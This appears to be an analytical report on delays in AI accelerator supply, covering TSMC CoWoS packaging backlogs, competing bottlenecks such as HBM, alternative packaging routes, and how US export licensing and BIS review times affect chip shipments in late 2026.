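Analysts often give a shortage as a share of demand, which makes it look smaller than it would as a share of output. In this example, packagers can fill 80% of orders, so the gap is 20% of demand. If the gap were 30%, orders would exceed output by 43%, and the wait would grow by 2.6 months in half a year.

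Delays continue after packaging output catches up with demand. Even if output rises to 125,000 wafers a month, enough to match new orders, a new order still waits 1.2 months because 150,000 wafers are ahead of it. At 135,000 a month, packagers reduce the backlog by 10,000 wafers each month and need 15 months to clear it. Even a small gap between orders and output adds to the backlog, so news that the gap has narrowed doesn't mean waits are getting shorter.

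### Who has to wait

Large customers reserve capacity, so the backlog falls on the others, whereas in a single queue everyone would wait equally long. The table shows the same example after six months, assuming that customers with reservations get everything they ordered.

| Output under reservation | Left for other customers each month | Ordered by other customers each month | Share of those orders filled | Extra wait for a new order without a reservation |
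|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 wafers | 125,000 wafers | 80% | 1.5 months |
| 60% | 40,000 wafers | 65,000 wafers | 62% | 3.8 months |
| 85% | 15,000 wafers | 40,000 wafers | 38% | 10 months |

A customer can also get only part of its order each month. If it needs 1,000 wafers a month for a year and gets 620, its first accelerators arrive on schedule, but the last ones come more than seven months late. If buyers choose another product in the meantime, the customer loses those sales.

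By December 2025, Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (Chen and Chen). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 53% of the capacity in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Its share may now fall, as Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take more in 2027 because AI agents also need ordinary processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia could still get more wafers if total capacity grows enough. For example, if its share fell from 60% to 50% while capacity grew from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000, its allocation would rise from 78,000 wafers a month to 100,000.

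TSMC checks its customers' forecasts for itself. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, C.C. Wei said he believed every customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC tracks the progress of data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call (2026).

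Customers have good reason to order more than they need. A company that needs 1,000 wafers but expects to get 62% of its order can ask for 1,600. Some of the backlog therefore consists of wafers that nobody will want once supply improves, and the real wait is shorter than the formula implies. Inflated orders also make it harder for TSMC to judge how much capacity to build.

Higher prices could shorten the queue by driving some buyers away, but Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (27 October 2026) relays a TrendForce report of a CoWoS price rise of up to 20%. TSMC has not confirmed the increase. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei for increases of 5 to 10% in basic wafer prices.

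A 20% price increase on a $17,000 CoWoS-L wafer would add $3,400, or about $210 for each of 16 packages, which is small for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI puts packaging at 15% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, so the increase would raise total component costs by only about 3%. Few buyers would cancel their orders over that, so TSMC has to decide who gets the capacity.

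### Why larger packages make it worse

Packaging capacity is reported in wafers, so the number of packages it can supply depends on how many interposers fit on each wafer. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 70,686 square millimetres. A lithography machine prints at most 858 square millimetres at once. An interposer 3.3 times that size takes up 2,831 square millimetres, and one 5.5 times that size takes up 4,719. Dividing the areas gives upper limits of about 25 and 15 interposers per wafer.

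The real numbers are lower because of the wafer's round edge. The table gives a simple geometric estimate for square interposers, with a 3 mm margin and no allowance for saw cuts. The last column gives the estimate for a square panel 300 mm on each side instead of a wafer.

| Interposer size, in printing fields | Limit from area alone | Whole squares on a round wafer | Whole squares on a square panel |
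|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 25 | 16–17 | 25 |
| 5.5 | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 14 | 5–6 | 3 | 4 |

Moving from 3.3 to 5.5 fields cuts the number of packages per wafer by about 40%. TSMC would need roughly 60 to 70% more capacity to make the same number of packages, which is about as much as it plans to add by 2027.

The buyer does get more silicon in each larger package. Ten 5.5-field interposers hold about as much silicon as 16 or 17 3.3-field ones, so the wafer still carries roughly the same computing power. Even larger interposers waste more of the wafer. Ten 5.5-field interposers use 67% of its area, but five nine-field interposers use only 55%, and three 14-field interposers use 51%.

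In the October transcript, Wei said that TSMC was already mass-producing five-field packages with good yields and was developing nine- and 14-field versions. If these larger packages arrive before square panels, they will use up packaging capacity faster than they add computing power.

### CoWoS capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the monthly figures come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI collected year-end estimates for 2023 to 2026, but newer reports give higher figures. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays an article from Taiwan's TechNews, gives 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and a planned 260,000 by 2028. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce range of 120,000 to 140,000 for the end of 2026. The only figure for 2027 comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers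 in 2027* (Chen, 2026), which attributes it to market chatter.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, older estimate | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, newer estimates | 120,000–140,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, techsoda |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 (rumoured) | Chen |
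| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) | AsiaAI.FYI |

Packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in three years if the newer estimates are right, but TSMC has still not caught up with demand. According to a forum post on TechPowerUp, TSMC told investors in October 2024 that it would double capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still exceed supply.

The shortage eased for a while in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but 83–86% for the rest of the year. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained scarce. A shortage of one version may therefore not show up in figures for CoWoS as a whole.

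By July 2026 packaging was scarce again. Wei told investors it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also said TSMC was short of testers because some products need far more testing than before. On 15 October, speaking about chips in general, he said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts, according to Yicai (2026).

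Analysts disagree about the size of the CoWoS shortfall. TrendForce estimated that it would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to techsoda. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies put it at about 30%, in a news report quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter. AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to expect a bottleneck until at least 2028.

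TrendForce's figures allow a rough estimate of the queue. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026 while the gap fell steadily from 20 to 10% of demand, unfilled orders would add up to about 200,000 wafers by December, or 1.6 months of output. If 50 to 60% of capacity is reserved and customers without reservations bear the whole backlog, they would wait three to four months. The estimate leaves out any backlog from 2025, which would lengthen the wait, and any inflated orders, which would shorten it. It also treats all packages as interchangeable, so a customer that needs the scarcest version of CoWoS could wait longer.

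### Which input is scarcest

Because an accelerator needs all its parts, the scarcest input sets the number of finished accelerators.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck, as newer accelerators carried much more of it, and the four large designers used nearly all the HBM supply in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

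Advanced logic was less of a constraint in those years. The same four companies used only about a tenth of the supply, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They could gain much less that way in packaging, because they already used most of the output. Epoch AI estimates their share of CoWoS at 87% in 2025, while another of its analyses, which assumes different manufacturing delays, puts it above 90%.

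Epoch AI's measurements end in December 2025, before Nvidia's main product moved to 3 nm with Rubin. TrendForce wrote in April 2026 that both CoWoS and 3 nm wafers were scarce, and that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates, packaging materials and production equipment. The table compares the four inputs.

| Input | Sign of a shortage in 2026 | When supply might improve |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Wei said in July that it limited customers' growth | Slightly by 2027, according to TrendForce |
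| HBM | All three makers had effectively sold out by May | After 2027, according to Epoch AI |
| 3 nm wafers | Wei called the gap "very big" in July | As new TSMC factories open in 2027 and 2028 |
| Substrates | Buyers were signing contracts for several years | As suppliers expand in 2027 and 2028 |

The evidence on substrates is the weakest. The remark about contracts comes from a blog post, Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), although TrendForce also lists substrates and the special glass cloth in them among the parts Nvidia secured early.

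Packaging seems to have been scarcer than wafers at TSMC, at least in July. Asked about competition from Intel, Wei said he welcomed it because customers could then put more TSMC wafers into packages. That makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but not enough packaging for them. In January TSMC's management had called its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, but it was answering a question about electricity and may not have been comparing wafers with packaging.

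Packaging and HBM are harder to rank as bottlenecks. techsoda argues that packaging is loosening and that HBM allocation now holds up deliveries. But Wei said in July that packaging limited his customers, which suggests that HBM is not the main constraint for everyone. Most likely, in late 2026 HBM limits the total number of accelerators, and packaging still limits customers that have memory under contract but too little CoWoS capacity reserved at TSMC.

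Packaging supply should improve before wafer and memory supply because companies can add packaging capacity faster than they can build new wafer or memory factories. If so, wafers and memory will probably limit accelerator production more than packaging does by 2028.

### Late launches or fewer chips

Most of the evidence on packaging shortages concerns the volume of accelerators supplied, and clear public cases of a shortage alone delaying a launch are hard to find. Blackwell came late mainly because of low yield, although TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity at the time.

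TrendForce reported that Google's late start in securing components held back the growth of its products, but did not report a missed launch date. Wei's July remark was also about growth. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia still faced shortages that month, even though it had reserved capacity. Three weeks later, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) described chip designers who had orders but could not get the capacity to fill them.

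Launches mostly stay on schedule because they need few wafers. At 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 98%, a company needs about 640 CoWoS wafers to launch with 10,000 accelerators, which is half a percent of TSMC's monthly output at the end of 2026. TSMC can find that much capacity for almost any customer, but it can't supply all of them with 50 times as much.

The delay therefore depends on a buyer's place in the supplier's order book and doesn't show up in launch dates. The first cloud company to receive a new accelerator may have no delay, while a smaller buyer may wait several months for the same product.

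### How capacity grows

TSMC has to add packaging lines to increase output much, because improving the process can no longer add many good packages. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported yields above 98% in May, so perfect yields would add only about 2% to the number of good packages.

Constructing a new building is the slowest way to add packaging capacity. According to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*, Wei said a new plant takes two to three years to build, and expanding production takes another year or two. He was speaking of factories in general, and a packaging plant may take less time because it is simpler than a wafer factory. TSMC can also install lines in existing buildings, or convert older lines, as it did for Blackwell.

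The next step is to get packaging equipment, which in July 2026 took at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's report on the plans for 2027, and suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get the orders. In late October Tom's Hardware put the lead time at eight months. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance, but in October he acknowledged that supply was tight.

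Workers then install the machines and run trial wafers, and customers test packages from the new line before accepting them. The table assumes that the building is ready and that customer testing takes about as long as an ordinary reliability programme.

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Wait for the machines | 7–9 months |
| Installation and trial wafers (assumed) | 2–3 months |
| Customer approval (assumed) | 2–3 months |
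| Total | 11–15 months |

The total is close to the 12 to 18 months that the blog Live in the Future gives for expanding a new packaging line to tens of thousands of wafers a month. Machines that TSMC ordered in mid-July 2026 would contribute to output between June and October 2027. If the rumoured 200,000 wafers a month depend on those orders, TSMC will probably reach that level late in 2027.

Packaging lines also need enough testers, substrates and memory. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 10 to 20% of that, or $6 billion to $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei said TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, which recently meant spending more on testers.

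TSMC has a reason not to build packaging lines faster, because it would pay for idle lines if its customers' forecasts were too high, even though those customers would gain from spare capacity. It can also end up with the wrong kind of lines, as the surplus of CoWoS-S in 2025 shows.

### Other packagers and other processes

For customers who cannot get enough CoWoS, the nearest alternative is an outsourced packager. ASE, Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC were already expanding in December 2025, according to Chen and Chen, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies have turned to Amkor and UMC. But these suppliers have little capacity to spare. Packagers raised prices as the shortage spread, according to Chen's July report, and *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging partners were still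 adding capacity.

Intel's bridge-based alternative, EMIB, places the bridges in the substrate, so no space is wasted at the edge of an interposer wafer. Intel planned to make packages 120 mm square from 2026, with up to 12 memory stacks and more than 20 bridges, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. By 2028 it wants to reach 120 by 180 mm, with room for more than 24 stacks. TrendForce mentions FOEB as another bridge-based process that is gaining customers.

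EMIB is still unproven at the volumes Google or Amazon would need. Live in the Future cites analysts who put its trial yield at about 90%, and estimates Intel's 2026 capacity at less than the equivalent of 200,000 CoWoS wafers. TSMC probably packages about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, assuming steady growth from 70,000 to 130,000 a month, so EMIB could add at most about a sixth to that.

A lower yield also wastes scarce parts. To get 1,000 good packages, a company needs 1,020 sets of dies and memory at a yield of 98% and 1,111 at 90%. A customer that moved from CoWoS at 98% to EMIB at 90% would need 9% more HBM for the same number of accelerators. Large EMIB packages also need large substrates with bridges inside them, and substrates are already in short supply.

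Square panels would hold more packages of every size. In the geometric estimate above, a panel holds about 1.5 times as many 3.3-field interposers as a round wafer, 1.8 times as many nine-field ones and 1.3 times as many 14-field ones. The gain comes partly from the panel's larger area and partly from a better fit at the edges. Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* that TSMC expected equipment for its panel process, CoPoS, in the middle of 2026. In July Wei said that a line for a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, presumably CoPoS, needed about another year to mature. CoPoS is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage before the second half of 2027, and TSMC will probably make few panels at first.

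New plants in Arizona are further off. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said it would probably pay for at least four more factories, including packaging plants, but he gave no schedule. AsiaAI.FYI points out that some wafers from Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. The flight adds only days, but until Arizona has enough packaging capacity, those wafers will have to wait for the same packaging lines as other customers' wafers.

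### Moving a finished design

An accelerator designer cannot simply send finished dies to another packager, because the solder bumps on a die have to match the structure beneath it. A full interposer can take fine bumps across the whole die, whereas a bridge package typically uses fine bumps above the bridges and coarser ones elsewhere. To switch between them, the designer may have to change the top layers of the die as well as the package.

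Even if the bumps can stay the same, engineers have to lay out a new interposer or substrate, check how the package bends and sheds heat, and make new test boards. They then build samples and repeat the reliability tests, because the new package puts different stresses on the same dies. The table gives rough durations based on the earlier figures for packaging, qualification and changes to a chip's wiring.

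| Step | Same die | New top layers on the die |
|---|---|---|
| New package design (assumed) | 2–4 months | 2–4 months |
| New masks and wiring layers | None | 2–2.5 months |
| Packaging and test of samples | 2 months | 2 months |
| Reliability qualification | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |
| Total | 6–9 months | 8–11.5 months |

The second column applies only if the designer has half-finished wafers in reserve. In both cases, the new packager also needs free capacity after the tests.

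Wei said that changing foundries takes about five years, including the time to learn the technology, make test chips, prepare capacity and increase production. Changing packagers takes much less time, and Wei has an interest in making customers think that leaving is difficult.

With the shorter estimates, switching packagers would take a customer at least six months and could lose it its place at TSMC, so switching makes little sense for a customer facing an extra wait of 1.5 months. A customer facing a wait of ten months might gain from switching, but only if the first samples work. Most companies are better off choosing a second packager for their next chip, when they can design the bumps and package to suit that packager from the start.

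## How US export licensing works and how long it takes

US export law can delay an accelerator at two points. A foundry or packager may need a licence to hand over chips it has made for another company, and the seller of a finished accelerator may need one to ship it. BIS reports that it decides applications in about two months on average, but more than half of the exporters in an early 2026 survey reported an average of more than six months.

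### Which sales need a licence

US controls also cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology. For advanced computing chips, these controls apply worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also apply when a company ships a chip from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new owner within the same country.

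Whether the law covers a chip depends mainly on its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main control category, 3A090.a, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit, and Blackwell and Rubin chips are well above the H100.

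Whether a chip needs a licence then depends on its destination and on who controls the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and an advanced accelerator needs a licence for any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

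The chip also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chip is going somewhere else. Enforcement of this requirement was in doubt for about a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, which left an opening for Chinese companies abroad. The department later closed it with guidance issued over a weekend.

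Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a higher than normal risk of diversion, where chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

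Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The exemption does not cover the older country groups, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but generally needs a licence to equip one in Saudi Arabia.

| Sale of an advanced accelerator | Licence needed? |
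|---|---|
| To a buyer in China or another D:5 country | Yes |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in any foreign country | Yes |
| To a buyer in a D:1 or D:4 country, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| To a Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes, since November 2026 |
| To an American company's data centre in Singapore | No, but the exporter must report it |
| To a German company in Germany | Usually not |
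| To any foreign data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes, since November 2026 |

### Data centres with Chinese customers

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy accelerators could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not apply to providing computing power over a network. The new rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for the hardware if the exporter knows that a data centre will use it to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

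Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or slightly more than four racks of 72 Blackwell processors. Data centres that share work and data over a network count together towards the limit. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies provide almost 16 million TPP in total, so they need a licence even though each is below the limit.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan buys accelerators for Japanese customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence to change their use. For many controlled goods, a foreign product is exempt if it contains only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exception does not apply here. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

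In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. These checks may delay even a sale that turns out to need no licence.

### When the new rule applies

News reports give different dates for the rule because BIS released it in stages. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 19 November. The table's last day for shipments is 30 days from 19 November, and its last day for existing services is 90 days from then.

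| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Protection ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence to continue |

The February deadline is tight because operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that applied on the first day would get an answer by 20 January if BIS took 62 days, its 2025 average, or on the day of the deadline if it took the full 90 days that the law normally allows. A 210-day review, typical for exporters to China in the survey, would end in mid-June. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could affect their next order of accelerators as well as the existing service.

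Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data-centre deals legally contestable. Until BIS or a court settles the matter, an operator can't be sure its past services were lawful, and a cautious seller may hold back a shipment for that reason alone.

### How an application moves through the government

Title 15, Section 750.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the licensing procedure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarises it in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. All the time limits are in calendar days.

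| Step | Time allowed | Days since BIS received the application |
|---|---|---|
| BIS reviews the application and can refer it to other agencies | 9 days | 9 |
| The other agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 days | 39 |
| If they disagree, committees of officials try to settle the matter | What remains of the 90 days | Up to 90 |
| BIS has either resolved the case or referred it to the president | | 90 |

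The other agencies are usually the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they all agree with BIS, a decision can come after about 39 days. If they don't, the case goes first to the Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. There are then 51 days left to resolve the dispute, or fewer if BIS needs some of them to issue the decision.

The 90-day limit excludes some periods, such as the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer a question. An exporter that takes 30 days to find out who owns its customer can therefore wait 120 days without BIS exceeding the limit. If BIS does exceed it, the application is not approved automatically, and the exporter has to keep waiting.

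The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes sends officials to check a buyer before it decides on a license application, but these checks are too rare to explain much of the delay. BIS completed 54 of them in fiscal 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

The review policy affects both whether a license is granted and how predictable the wait is. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse the license, and the applicant has to show why its sale should be an exception. Most exporters can guess the outcome, and many will not apply. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, the intended use and the safeguards without presuming an outcome.

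Case-by-case review gives the exporter a better chance of approval but requires more investigation and negotiation. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register introduced this kind of review for exports of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. It requires evidence on matters including the supply for American customers, foundry capacity and the buyer's screening of remote users. The November rule also uses case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A lenient policy can therefore lead to longer waits than a strict one, since companies that expect a refusal don't apply and aren't counted in the statistics.

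### Checks before the chip leaves the foundry

A foundry can't always tell what a chip is for. The layout sometimes comes from a small company with unknown owners, and the dies may go to a packager in another country. BIS tried to address this problem in January 2025 with a rule on foundry due diligence, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

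According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule covers logic chips made on a 16 or 14 nm process or finer, as well as those with non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the silicon surface. BIS presumes that each of these chips belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption applies to phone processors and network chips as well as accelerators, so the foundry or packager has to overcome it or get a licence.

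There were originally three ways to overcome it:

- The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers or meets the conditions for an "authorised" one.
- The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has too few transistors to be an advanced accelerator.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and verifies the number of transistors.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). An H100 has about 80 billion. The limit applies to the packaged chip, which explains why the rule involves packagers. A foundry that makes a die with 10 billion transistors cannot know from the die whether a customer will put one or eight of them in a package.

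Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are approved designers, so the presumption shouldn't delay their chips at TSMC. Smaller companies relied mostly on the transistor count. ETNews reports that BIS has approved 24 OSATs worldwide for this purpose, including six Korean companies, among them Samsung. Companies have to apply to get on the lists, according to an April 2026 BIS notice.

The November 2026 rule removes both transistor-count routes for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries. In those cases, only the designer's own approval or authorisation can now overcome the presumption. According to ETNews, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the limit.

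The change also affects companies whose chips could never train a large AI model. Suppose a Singaporean company designs a 7 nm network chip with five billion transistors. In October, an approved packager could have counted the transistors and shipped the chip. Now the company must become an approved or authorised designer, or its foundry needs a licence.

TSMC reacted at once by halting affected orders on processes of 16 nm and below, according to unnamed sources cited on 20 November in the Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

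A licence problem at the foundry can delay a product more than one at the point of sale. The seller of a finished accelerator can often apply for a licence when it receives the order, so the review and manufacturing overlap. If the foundry stops the order before starting the wafers, manufacturing cannot begin until the review ends. Europractice's 7 nm prototype run takes 121 days from tape-out to shipment. A 62-day review beforehand would bring the total to 183 days, and a 210-day review would bring it to 331 days, or almost 11 months.

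### What the measurements show

BIS measures how long it takes to process an application, while CSIS asked companies for their own averages. The 2023 figure covers the fiscal year that ended in September and comes from an earlier BIS report that CSIS cites.

| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fiscal 2023 | Average for all processed applications | 38 days |
| BIS | 2024 | Average for all processed applications | 60 days |
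| BIS | 2025 | Average for all processed applications | 62 days |
| CSIS | Survey, January–March 2026 | Companies with an average above 180 days | 56% |
| CSIS | Survey, January–March 2026 | Median of company averages where China is a main market | 210 days |
| CSIS | Survey, January–March 2026 | Median of company averages for the others | 135 days |

CSIS sent its survey through three trade associations for the chip, chip-equipment and information technology industries, and received 31 usable responses. Only 22% of respondents reported average licensing times within the legal limit. Almost all were large companies with full-time export staff, so inexperience with the paperwork is unlikely to have caused the delays.

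These figures are based on very few companies. The medians come from 20 companies that export mainly to China and seven others, and the published percentages are consistent with 27 answers in total. If so, 56% is 15 companies and 22% is six. If the 27 were a random sample, the true share with averages above 180 days would be between about 37% and 72%. The median of seven companies is the fourth-longest wait, and one more answer could shift it by weeks.

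The respondents were also not a random sample. Companies with long waits had more reason to answer, and the associations have an interest in faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges both problems. Self-selection can make long reviews look more common than they are, but 15 large exporters would be unlikely to report averages of more than six months if such reviews hardly existed.

Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different mixes of applications. BIS's average includes everything that needs a licence, from chemicals to aircraft parts, and many of those goods go to friendly countries. About two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and China was a main market for 77% of respondents. Suppose ordinary applications took 38 days in 2025, the same as the overall average in 2023, and difficult ones took 210. The overall average would be 62 days if 14% of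 applications were difficult, or about 4,300 of the 30,500. That is more than enough to include the applications of a few dozen chip companies.

The two averages also weight companies differently. BIS averages over applications, so a company with 1,000 applications counts a thousand times as much as a company with one, while the survey counts each company once. If companies with few but sensitive applications wait longest, the survey will show a longer typical wait even when everyone reports accurately.

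Pending cases are another likely source of the gap. BIS's figure covers only applications it has processed, so it leaves out one that has waited a year without an answer. Suppose exporters file 100 applications a month, and the agency decides 90 of them in 40 days and sets ten aside. During the first year, its average stays at 40 days. If it decides the other ten after 400 days, the average for all 100 is 76 days. A long freeze can therefore make an agency look faster than it is, and the average will jump when the freeze ends.

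BIS's average of 62 days is, as the agency says, significantly less than the 90-day benchmark, but the benchmark is a limit for each application. In the example with 14% difficult cases, the average would be well below 90 days even though more than 4,000 applications took over 180 days.

The trends are harder to reconcile. BIS's average review time barely changed between 2024 and 2025, after rising by more than half since fiscal 2023. Yet 78% of the CSIS respondents said their reviews had lengthened over the previous 12 months, and 67% called the increase significant. Semiconductor reviews may have slowed while others sped up, or the slowest cases may still have been pending when BIS calculated its average. These two effects can't be separated without figures for each product and destination.

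For an accelerator bound for China, 210 days seems a better planning figure than 62, although the survey also covered other products. There is no record yet for Singapore or Malaysia because the requirement is only weeks old. Two to five months would be a reasonable first guess, with more time for a data centre with Chinese customers, since BIS has little experience judging cloud services.

### Why reviews take so long

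One explanation for the delays is a shortage of staff. Respondents told CSIS that applications take a long time to reach a licensing officer, and that BIS has too few people who understand semiconductors. CSIS considers the delays consistent with a lack of capacity. BIS reports a major increase in enforcement staff in 2026 but mentions no similar increase in licensing staff.

The November rule will probably bring BIS more applications. Companies in the five added countries, data centres with Chinese customers and foundries that can no longer rely on transistor counts all have new reasons to apply, though sellers may abandon some of these deals instead. If BIS kept deciding 30,500 applications a year but received 10% more, its backlog would grow by 3,050 in a year, or about 36 days of work.

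Several respondents said that applications for China seemed to be waiting for final approval until BIS's leaders gave guidance on policy. Staff shortages alone can't explain why applications would stop at that stage. The reported processing times are consistent with a hold on these applications. A third of companies reported averages above 240 days, all between 300 and 390. A shortage of officers would probably produce a smoother spread, while a hold delays a particular group of cases until somebody lifts it. This is only a hint, because the group has about nine companies and people tend to round long waits to "ten months" or "a year".

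A policy hold is harder to plan for than a slow review, because even officials may not know when the policy will change, whereas an exporter waiting in a queue can ask how many applications are ahead of its own. Every respondent named the length of reviews as a main problem, and 71% also named the lack of transparency. Some companies had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where their applications stood, which gives an advantage to those that can afford it. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, but some of the increase may have come from exporters asking about late applications.

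The 43-day government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 also slowed reviews at BIS and the agencies it consults, but its effect on the annual average was probably modest. If BIS received roughly as many applications as it processed, about 84 arrived each day. If all work had stopped, some 4,400 applications already under review would have been delayed by 43 days each, and 3,600 new ones by about half that on average. Averaged over 30,500 applications, the delay comes to about nine days, provided the agencies caught up straight afterwards. The shutdown itself would have delayed any single application by at most 43 days, far too little to turn a two-month review into a ten-month one.

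The government denies that licensing has broken down. In its annual report, it says BIS processed licences "expeditiously" and accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" them. According to the report, that administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can often get without one. Most of these licences were for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new Entity List licences, all for unusual situations such as closing down a business in a country under sanctions.

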